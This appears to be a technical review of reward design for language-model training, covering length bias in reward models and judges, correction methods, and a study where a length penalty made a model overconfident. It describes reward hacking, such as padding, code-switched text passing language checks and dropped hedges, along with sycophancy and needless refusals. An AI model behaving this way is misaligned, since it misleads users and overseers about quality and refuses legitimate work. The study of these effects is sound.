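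Even a gate does not rule out a response completely. A reward of 0 leaves the response's factor exp(R/β) at 1, so the ideal policy still gives it some probability, though much less than a good response if β is small. He et al. set the reward for rejected translations to minus infinity, which makes the factor 0. This works because their method samples eight translations and trains only on the best one. GRPO cannot use an infinite penalty because it averages the rewards in each group.

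Each of these rules is only as reliable as its language detector. *AdaMame* (2026) shows that a detector that reports only the main language can give a perfect score to text that repeatedly switches languages. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) gives an example of supposedly Thai reasoning full of Chinese and English words, apparently with just enough Thai to pass the check. *Mending the Holes* (2026) therefore adds a second tool that looks for passages in other languages. Su's and Zhang's teams both check the script, which catches Chinese characters in Thai or Tibetan text but could not distinguish German from English.

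### What the Tibetan evaluation shows

Zhang and colleagues tested the language check by varying the translation reward. Some versions included BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference. The table shows the average cosine similarity after training.

| Reward | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Similarity and language check | 0.716 |
| BLEU and language check | 0.638 |
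| BLEU, similarity and language check | 0.618 |
| BLEU and similarity | 0.231 |

Without the language check, the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese, and similarity fell well below the 0.559 measured before reinforcement learning. This supports including the check, but it does not confirm that similarity alone rewards mixed text, because if it did, the mixed outputs should have scored high on average. A run with similarity as the only reward component would have tested this directly, but Zhang and colleagues report none. Similarity is also both part of the reward and the measure of success.

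In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge their model against one fine-tuned on all the available examples without reinforcement learning. For translation, the judge preferred the fine-tuned model in 59.2% of cases and their model in 33.5%. For headlines, it preferred their model by 51.2% to 35.1%. After translation training, their model also averaged higher on a Chinese reading test, at 47.0 compared with 41.8. Adding a length reward for translation did not improve quality and lowered the reading score by about 2 points. Zhang and colleagues report no results for other weights, so the effect of the 1.5 to 1.0 ratio is unknown.

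## Chat assistants: length inside the reward model and the judge

In the systems described so far, developers chose the style and content components and could adjust their weights. Chat assistants often learn instead from a reward model's single score, which can also mix style with content, but with weights that nobody sets. Length is the most common example of a style feature that affects this score.

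### How length enters the score

Developers usually train a reward model on people's comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the scores of two responses to the same prompt into a probability:

probability that people prefer response 1 = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

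The preference data records which response won, but not why. If longer responses win more often, giving them higher scores improves the reward model's predictions. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the time, and the reward model can detect only which response is longer. The best fit then scores the longer response higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A real reward model also learns from the content, but its score can still include a length bonus, which acts as a style component whose weight nobody chose. A policy can then get a higher reward on almost any prompt by writing more.

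### How much of the improvement was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter models in three settings with PPO, the algorithm GRPO is based on.

| Setting | Source of the preferences | Average tokens before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
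|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | People comparing answers to general questions | 100 → 230 | 2.0% |
| Stack | Upvotes on answers to technical questions | 203 → 257 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | Model-written conversations, with one response made worse on purpose | 59 → 94 | 27.2% |

To calculate the last column, they grouped the responses into 20-token ranges of length and compared the average rewards before and after training within each group. Suppose that before training, 90% of responses are short, with an average reward of 0, and 10% are long, with an average of 1. After training, 10% are short, with an average of 0.1, and 90% are long, with an average of 1.1. The overall average rises from 0.1 to 1.0, but the average within each group rises by only 0.1. About 11% of the gain (0.1 of 0.9) therefore comes from something other than length.

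The 2.0% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. Singhal and colleagues repeated the training with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the average length at 120 tokens, and the figure rose only to 15.1%. The Stack model's responses were already close to the length limit, so it had less to gain from writing more.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that measures only length:

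R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The target L was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A 78-token answer to a WebGPT question therefore scores 0.5, regardless of its content. The next table shows how often simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, preferred each system's responses to those of the model before reinforcement learning. The average number of tokens is in brackets. The last column shows the results of picking the longest of eight responses from the original model, with no training.

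| Setting | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward came within two percentage points of the learned reward in every setting. The annotators' preference for long text cannot fully explain this, because picking the longest of eight responses produced longer text for WebGPT and RLCD but win rates near 50%. Removing the KL penalty lowered the win rate for RLCD from 64% to 51%, even though the average response grew from 98 to 163 tokens.

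Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, so the model has to add description to make its answers longer. If so, the reference model served partly as a content objective, as it did when Wang and colleagues simplified research abstracts using a reward with no meaning component. The learned reward models may have measured more than length, but these win rates give little evidence that they did.

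The preference data only slightly favored longer responses, which won 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Yet among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs. Their most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer response.

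Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by removing pairs until, for any given difference in length, longer and shorter responses won equally often. This helped in only one setting. In WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. In RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed. In Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the policy trained on the balanced reward model wrote responses averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before reinforcement learning. The annotators preferred these responses to the ordinary PPO model's 57% of the time. A reward model can therefore predict recorded preferences less accurately and still train a better policy.

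### Separate outputs for length and quality

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each character or token. But reward models use different scales, so a penalty that works for one can be too weak or too strong for another. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, training with a length penalty failed to raise the reward in two of the three settings. Later methods try to measure the effect of length before correcting for it.

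Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). During training, the sum of the two predicts people's choices, while an additional term pushes the effect of length into the second output:

length loss = |correlation of r_Q with length| − correlation of r_L with length

The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when r_Q is uncorrelated with length and r_L is perfectly correlated with it. Another term keeps the weights of the two outputs at right angles, so that they draw on different parts of the model's internal representation. Chen, Zhu and colleagues then discarded r_L and trained the policy on r_Q.

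The test data came from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and rated. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% when people had chosen the longer response, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% when they had chosen the shorter one. Overall accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2%.

The correlation between r_Q and length was only −0.03, but we can calculate from the accuracies above that r_Q still scored the longer response higher in about 73% of the test pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. People chose the longer response in 66% of pairs. The correlation may be near zero despite this remaining preference for length because Chen, Zhu and colleagues calculated it across responses to many different prompts. Such a correlation can be zero even if longer responses score higher within each prompt.

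### Fitting the effect of length

A developer can also correct a reward model without retraining it. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias at each length from the scores of responses of similar length, giving more weight to the closest ones. They then subtract it from the difference between two scores:

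corrected difference = (r₁ − r₂) − (expected score at length 1 − expected score at length 2)

Suppose a 1,500-character response scores 2.5 and a 500-character response scores 1.8, so the longer one leads by 0.7. If responses of these lengths usually score 2.2 and 1.0, length alone predicts a lead of 1.2. Subtracting this from 0.7 gives a corrected difference of −0.5, so the shorter response wins.

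Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Combining their method with a fixed length penalty raised the average score by 3.11 points. Their method alone reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.29 to 0.02, while the penalty alone reduced it only to 0.21.

They also used the corrected scores to choose training pairs for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on preferred and rejected responses. Using the corrected scores instead of the original ones raised a length-adjusted win rate by about 9.5 points for a Llama model and 7 for a Gemma model.

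Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, retrained the reward model instead. Their method, FiMi-RM, uses a small second network that sees only a response's length and predicts a score f(length). The two networks take turns training, switching every eight steps:

- The small network maximizes |correlation of r with f(length)|.
- The reward model minimizes |correlation of r with f(length)| + the usual preference loss.

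The small network learns how length affects the reward, and the reward model learns to predict preferences without that effect. The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore be too small for short responses or too large for long ones. Huang and colleagues' local averages can also follow a curve, so FiMi-RM differs mainly in changing the reward model itself.

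The table shows how often the reward models agreed with the recorded preference.

| Reward model | All pairs | Preferred response longer | Preferred response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The longer response was the recorded preference in 58% of the pairs. The ordinary Qwen reward model favoured it in about 65%, and the one corrected with FiMi-RM in about 57%. In this test, FiMi-RM removed most of the extra preference for length with almost no change in overall accuracy.

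### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, corrected the reward model's internal representation. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, the vector h. Fein and colleagues compared the average vector for verbose correct answers with the average for concise correct answers. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents verbosity. They removed the part of h that lies along it:

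corrected h = h − (p · h) p

Here p · h measures how far h extends in the direction p. In most reward models, the last layer multiplies h by a list of weights v to get the score. Removing the direction therefore changes the score by −(p · h)(v · p). This removes the extra credit for verbosity if v · p is positive, or the penalty for it if v · p is negative.

Both cases occurred. Fein and colleagues had a language model write one correct and one incorrect solution to each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The model then rewrote the correct solutions at greater length, to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often five reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after the correction.

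| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, a reward model from 2023, could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length. Its 83.7% on verbose solutions came from their length, so the correction lowered it to about chance.

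The other four models are newer, and their developers had curated the training data to avoid a preference for verbosity. These models had the opposite fault and often scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. For the AllenAI model, the correction reduced the gap between concise and verbose solutions from 25 percentage points to 6.4. For Skywork-Llama, the gap shrank only from 7.5 to 5.5, and the change in its accuracy on verbose solutions was not statistically significant.

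The correction did little harm to accuracy elsewhere. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, the reward models' average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues also tested *best-of-N* selection, which uses a reward model to score N responses to the same prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. With 64 responses to each mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of this gain came from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while no other model changed by more than 0.2 points.

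In the same test, Huang and colleagues' calibration lowered average accuracy to 61.2%. It had worked as intended on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for chat assistants, where it cut the average correlation between length and reward across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. Within single prompts, however, the average correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12 after calibration, while removing the direction lowered it to 0.04.

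Correcting for length across prompts can create a length bias that was not there before. Suppose essays average 1,000 words and score 3, while factual answers average 50 words and score 1. Within each prompt, length has no effect on the score. A straight line fitted to all the responses attributes the 2-point difference to the extra 950 words. Subtracting that effect lowers the score of a 1,100-word essay by 0.42 points more than that of a 900-word essay on the same subject.

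Some other surface features have a simple direction. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Removing a direction for expressions of uncertainty almost eliminated the drop.

The effect of resemblance to a particular model's writing is harder to remove from reward scores. Fein and colleagues measured this resemblance by comparing a response's probability under one language model with its probability under several others. Every reward model's scores correlated with this measure for some language models. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.37. A reward model may therefore give credit for a familiar style as well as for content, and a policy trained on its scores could learn to imitate that style. Fein and colleagues found no single direction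 that captured the effect.

### When length carries content

The main objection to these corrections is that longer answers can contain more facts. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so the true correlation between length and preference may not be zero.

Huang and colleagues' method assumes that responses of different lengths are equally good on average. Suppose instead that every useful fact adds 1 to the quality of a response and takes 30 words. Length then predicts quality perfectly, and subtracting its effect leaves every response with the same score, whether it contains one fact or ten.

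The loss is much smaller when length and quality are weakly correlated. If their correlation is ρ, removing the linear effect of length leaves 1 − ρ² of the variance in quality. With a correlation of 0.3, 91% remains, and with 0.7, about half does. Developers don't know the true correlation, because people's choices reflect both useful detail and a preference for long answers.

The correlation between length and reward is also not enough to tell whether a reward model overvalues length. On RewardBench 2, the AllenAI reward model gave longer responses higher scores, with a correlation of 0.37, yet it scored verbose mathematics solutions too low. A developer who saw only the positive correlation might have penalized long responses further. Fein and colleagues' correction slightly raised the scores of the longest responses, and the correlation increased to 0.44.

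Zhao and colleagues reply that lower accuracy on pairs with a longer preferred response does not mean the reward model has become worse at judging quality. A program that always chose the longer response would get all of those pairs right without assessing quality. They also point to better results after training. With the corrected Qwen reward model, DPO produced responses averaging 174 tokens instead of 254. GPT-4 preferred them to the original model's responses 67.3% of the time, up from 61.7% with the ordinary reward model.

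That win rate was not adjusted for length. Since GPT-4 tends to favour longer text, a higher win rate with shorter responses is good evidence that the correction removed little useful content. But the responses were short even before the correction, so the result may not apply to tasks that need a long explanation.

Developers also do not have to remove the whole effect of length. Huang and colleagues show that multiplying the estimated bias by a constant makes the correction weaker or stronger. Some reward models give verbosity an explicit weight. Either way, the developer has to decide how much length should count, which is the same choice as setting the weight of a style component.

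Fein and colleagues define the goal more narrowly. In their view, length may affect the score, but verbosity alone should not make a wrong answer beat a correct one. They also built their direction from pairs in which both solutions were correct, so that it would represent verbosity and not correctness. Still, the longer solutions explained each step in more detail, which could help a student. That help doesn't affect the test result, because the test measures only whether the answer is right. Fein and colleagues note that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing.

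Most of these results come from fixed test pairs, best-of-N selection or DPO, while Lamparth and colleagues examined what happens when training optimizes a corrected reward further.

### Judges with the same bias

Developers often use a language model to judge chat assistants, and that judge may favour length for the same reasons as the reward model. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. If both the reward model and GPT-4 give extra credit for length, a policy can improve its reward and its test result by writing longer responses.

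AlpacaEval's developers therefore added a *length-controlled win rate* in 2024. It comes from a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. In simplified form:

log-odds of a win = model term + instruction term + c × length difference

Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of winning, and higher log-odds mean a higher chance. After fitting the regression, the program recalculates the win rate with the length difference set to zero. Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to 0.2 and the length difference adds 0.5. The predicted win rate is then 67% with the actual lengths and 55% after the adjustment.

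Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between two responses, faces the same problem with human judges. Its style control adds terms for length and formatting to the model that produces its ratings:

log-odds that A beats B = rating of A − rating of B + effects of differences in length and formatting

The formatting terms use the number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. If users favour responses with many lists, the regression can attribute some of that preference to formatting instead of raising the rating of every model that uses lists.

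Huang and colleagues compared several ways of correcting such rankings. They used eight reward models to rank 184 language models on AlpacaEval's instructions. After calibration, one reward model's ranking correlated at 0.975 with an Arena ranking from February 2024. The corrected rankings usually agreed better with a length-adjusted version of the Arena ranking than with the ordinary one.

They also asked five language models to answer normally, in as much detail as possible, and as concisely as possible, and measured how much each model's win rate varied between the three versions. Across the eight reward models, the variation ranged from 9.5% to 18.3% with AlpacaEval's regression and from 9.0% to 11.8% with their own calibration. Some variation should remain, since a very concise answer can leave out information the user needs.

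Researchers still use the length-controlled win rate. Fein and colleagues reported it in 2026 but warn that it estimates a single adjustment from all the examples. The effect of length may differ between a request for a definition and a request for a travel plan, so the adjustment can be wrong for new prompts or for choosing among responses to one prompt. Huang and colleagues' calibration had a similar weakness in best-of-N selection.

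These regressions also cannot separate padding from useful detail. If a model writes more when a question needs a fuller answer, and judges prefer those answers, the regression can attribute part of the benefit of thoroughness to length. It estimates how a judge would choose if the lengths were equal, but nobody has seen the shorter response the model would have written, which might have left out repetition or an essential warning. Adjusting for length, headings, lists and bold text also leaves every other feature of style in the score, including a confident tone.

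If a developer removes length from the reward and then measures progress with a length-controlled win rate, both steps may discount the same useful detail, and a loss of content could go unnoticed. Tests with known answers can reveal such a loss in mathematics, but open-ended responses need another check.

*ODIN* compares policies whose responses have about the same average length. Eight college students rated responses to 60 prompts at each of three lengths, and they preferred the policies trained with the two-output reward model each time. Matching lengths avoids estimating the effect of length, but it cannot show which policy is better at choosing how much to write.

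## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

A developer who wants shorter responses can subtract a length penalty from the reward model's score. Lamparth and colleagues did this with a small chat model. Its responses became shorter, but it answered more questions wrongly and stated higher confidence in its answers. They call the general problem *reward bias substitution*, in which a correction makes the reward depend less on one surface feature, and training then changes another feature that the reward favours.

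### Twelve training runs

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset for training chat assistants. The reward was

R = reward model score − λ × tokens / 100

The score came from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the previous section. The penalty strength λ was 0, 4 or 8, so the highest setting deducted 8 points per 100 tokens. Lamparth and colleagues trained four models at each setting, changing only the random seed. Each run lasted 600 steps, with four responses per prompt, a limit of 256 tokens and a β of 0.02. No program could check the answers to these prompts, so the penalty applied to both good and bad responses, unlike the conditional length reward in mathematics.

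They then tested the models on two sets of 1,000 questions. One was from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The other was from TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, for which the model had to write its own answer and state the probability that it was correct. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, compared these answers with the known ones.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
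|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model states 90% and 70% for two correct answers, and 80% and 60% for two wrong ones. The correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Confidence that is unrelated to correctness gives an AUROC of 0.5.

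AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so lowering them all by the same amount would not improve it. Calibration error depends on the values themselves, because it is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence.

The changes at λ = 8 came from the length penalty, because confidence, AUROC and accuracy barely changed in the control runs, which had λ = 0 but used the same prompts, reward model and number of steps. The control was needed because reinforcement learning might make a model overconfident even without a penalty. Lamparth and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from other researchers that it makes responses more assertive.

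The model became more overconfident mainly because it got more answers wrong. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, its accuracy fell by 0.15 and its average confidence rose by 0.04, which widened the gap between them from 0.24 to 0.43.

The size of the accuracy drop is uncertain. At λ = 8, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52, which suggests that the four runs differed widely. That interval is still below the one for λ = 0, which is 0.53 to 0.58. At λ = 4, the signs of overconfidence were borderline statistically significant.

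### Why a length penalty could raise confidence

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the extra tokens that hedging requires. They cite evidence that language models can write longer responses when they are unsure, because they add qualifications. At λ = 8, a ten-token hedge adds 0.8 points to the penalty. Fein and colleagues found that reward models also tend to score hedged answers lower, so deleting the hedge can raise the reward model's score as well as reduce the penalty.

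They did not test this explanation directly. One direct test would be to compare responses of equal length to the same prompt and check whether the more confident ones get higher rewards. The explanation also assumes that a model which learns to drop hedges from ordinary writing will state higher probabilities when asked for a number.

The fall in accuracy is harder to explain, since deleting "I think" does not make a correct answer wrong. The stable MMLU score suggests that the model did not lose knowledge in general. More frequent refusals could also lower TriviaQA accuracy, but Lamparth and colleagues did not count them. They consider this explanation unlikely because the grader compared responses with known answers, but a refusal would also fail that comparison.

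Length may also be connected to flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged the poster to be at fault in every case. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement with the user. However, when the same models gave separate verdicts on who was at fault, those verdicts had no reliable connection with the length of their responses.

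The GRPO runs showed no clear increase in *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear. When a user questioned a correct answer, the model switched to a wrong one in 58% of cases at λ = 0, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8. The rate was already 65% before training, which left less room for an increase.

The experiment used one 3-billion-parameter policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a single language model graded all the TriviaQA answers. The code is public, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment independently. The closest parallel is an earlier study by Miao and colleagues (2025), described by Lamparth and colleagues, which used the same kind of length penalty on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a different reward model. GPT-4's preference for the penalized models' responses still declined late in training, and the remaining fault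 was excessive caution, including needless refusals. The evidence for this caution is a set of examples, with no comparison to models trained without the penalty. If the excessive caution is real, a length penalty can make one model too confident and another too cautious, so developers cannot assume which feature will change.

### Possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether average true quality changed and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one changed.

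| True quality | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Success with a side effect |
| The same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

They classify the λ = 8 runs as harmful substitution, taking TriviaQA accuracy as the measure of true quality and stated confidence as the spurious feature. If MMLU accuracy were the measure, the same runs would count as neutral substitution. The definition of substitution is also broader than the name suggests, because a decrease in the other feature counts as a change too, so the policy does not have to exploit that feature more than before.

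Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because it removes something useful, such as the detail in longer answers. A developer can distinguish these causes by training at several lower strengths. If a weaker correction improves quality over no correction, the original one was too strong. If none does, adjusting the strength will not help.

### Why a fixed audit set is not enough

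Developers often test a corrected reward model on an audit set, for example by counting how often it ranks the better of two stored responses higher. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such audit score can always distinguish success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even if it uses the true quality of every stored response.

The proof describes each response with three numbers, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The two rewards are

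original reward = length + confidence + quality

corrected reward = confidence + quality

True quality is the third number alone. In the audit set, the three numbers vary independently, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proof changes only the reference model, so the audit set, both rewards and every score computed from them stay the same.

In each reference model, the three numbers again have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but length can be correlated with confidence or quality. Training multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(R/β). When the numbers follow a normal distribution and the reward adds them up, this shifts their averages without changing their correlations. The reward for length raises average length by 1/β, and it raises any feature correlated with length by that correlation divided by β. Removing length from the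 reward reverses those shifts:

change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / β

change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality) / β

The table shows four reference models with β = 1. The 0.1 in the third row stands for any small positive correlation.

| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
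| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit gives the same result in all four cases, although the correction improves quality in two and lowers it in the other two. If longer responses contained more hedging, length and confidence would be negatively correlated. With a correlation of −0.5, removing the reward for length would raise confidence by 0.5. Confidence also rose in the GRPO runs.

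The theorem shows that identical audit results can lead to different outcomes, but audit scores can still be informative. In an experiment described by Lamparth and colleagues, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise, optimized a policy against each, and judged each policy with the other reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and its policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy helped predict policy performance, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce substantially different policies.

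The theorem also has an exception. If the audit set is a sample of the reference model's responses, a developer who knows β can weight each response by exp(R/β) to estimate what the trained policy would write. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the reference model rarely produces.

The choice of audit set can also affect the correction, because developers use the set to estimate how strongly the reward depends on length. In a simulation with a curved reward, Lamparth and colleagues changed only the average of the targeted feature in the audit set. With one average, the correction raised quality by 0.14 but had a side effect, while with another it caused harmful substitution and lowered quality by 0.10.

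### Testing the policy's own responses

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a different test is sufficient. In this test, a developer measures true quality and every untargeted spurious feature in responses from the policy trained on the original reward and the policy trained on the corrected reward. The proof is short because these measurements define the outcomes.

Their checklist for anyone publishing a correction has four main points:

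- Use the corrected reward model for best-of-N selection or a short training run, and report the change in quality.
- Report changes in features that the correction does not target. The list should cover at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
- Report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction.
- Repeat the test with at least two reference models from different families.

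The spread of the scores matters because a correction can shrink or stretch it. At a fixed β, this changes how far the ideal policy moves from the reference model, but a test of ranking accuracy cannot detect a change in spread.

Lamparth and colleagues say that even a thorough test can rule out substitution only among the features the developer chooses to measure. They cite an audit of the same Skywork reward model by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026). The audit tested 17 candidate features and found 10 that raised the reward but made a response worse according to a language model judge. These included triple spaces between words, which few developers would think to measure, and an invented quotation from a named official.

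Averages can hide changes too. If a model becomes too confident about medicine and too hesitant about history, its average confidence may stay the same.

True quality is the hardest part to measure. TriviaQA has known answers, but a person or a model has to judge a letter or an explanation, and that judge may share the reward model's biases. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend a judging procedure that does not depend on how the developer specified the reward.

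### Two published corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues applied part of this test to two length corrections from the previous section: Huang and colleagues' calibration and Fein and colleagues' removal of a verbosity direction. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to generate 64 responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts, and used five reward models to select the best response before and after each correction.

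The table shows the average correlation between length and reward among responses to the same prompt. It also shows the length-controlled win rate of the responses chosen after each correction against those chosen before it, where 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After removal | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
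| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration had nearly removed the correlation between length and reward across all prompts. Within single prompts, where best-of-N selection takes place, calibration turned three positive correlations negative and made AllenAI's negative correlation stronger. The win rate fell significantly for two reward models and rose significantly for two others, but always stayed within two percentage points of 50%.

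On the GSM8K mathematics problems, calibration shifted the correlations the other way for the four newer reward models. The correlation for AllenAI's model rose from 0.03 to 0.15, and the accuracy of the solutions that model chose fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. This drop accounts for most of the average loss of accuracy after calibration.

Removing the verbosity direction did better overall, with a significant gain on AlpacaEval for four of the five reward models. AllenAI was again the exception: its correlation with length within prompts moved almost to zero, but its win rate was the lowest in the table. We therefore can't tell whether the chosen responses improved from a length measurement alone, even one taken within prompts.

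Several things limit this comparison. Lamparth and colleagues used one calibration strength throughout instead of tuning it for each reward model. They did not measure confidence or other untargeted features in the chosen responses, so they cannot tell whether the failures were overcorrection or substitution. Choosing the best of 64 responses is only a rough stand-in for training. Lamparth, Fein and a third author of the paper also helped develop the removal method, which did better.

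### Thirty published works

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to certify success under their definition. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for the two corrections above comes from the new tests. Another twelve reported better quality in the policy's own responses but did not track a stated list of other features. The remaining thirteen did not measure how quality changed in the policy's own responses. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence.

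If the quality measurements in the group of twelve are right, those corrections succeeded, whether or not they had a side effect. Lamparth and colleagues argue that harmful substitution is possible in these cases too, but that would require the measured improvement to be misleading.

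## Style transfer and assistant tuning: fixed, adaptive and predicted weights

In most cases so far, designers set the weights by hand. Wang and colleagues, for example, tried random values when they trained a model to simplify research abstracts. A designer can also fit the weights to people's judgements, let them change during training, or estimate what a set of weights would produce before training with them.

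### Weights in order of importance

Style transfer means rewriting a text in another style while keeping its content. Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, trained a model to do this at several strengths. It rewrote news summaries for four reading levels, from elementary school to college, and Yelp reviews for five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. No matching pairs of texts existed, so GPT-4o-mini wrote them and a classifier kept the ones that reached the requested level. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5-large, a Google model with 783 million parameters, on these pairs. They then trained it with PPO on the reward

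R = 0.5 × sentence style + 0.3 × lexical style + 0.2 × consistency

The sentence style score for readability is highest when the text matches a target on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' summaries. The score for sentiment is the probability that a classifier assigns to the requested star rating.

Lexical style compares the words in the output with the typical vocabulary of each level. The program represents both as vectors, measures the cosine similarity between them, and converts the similarities into shares:

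lexical style = exp(similarity to target level / 0.01) / sum over all levels of exp(similarity / 0.01)

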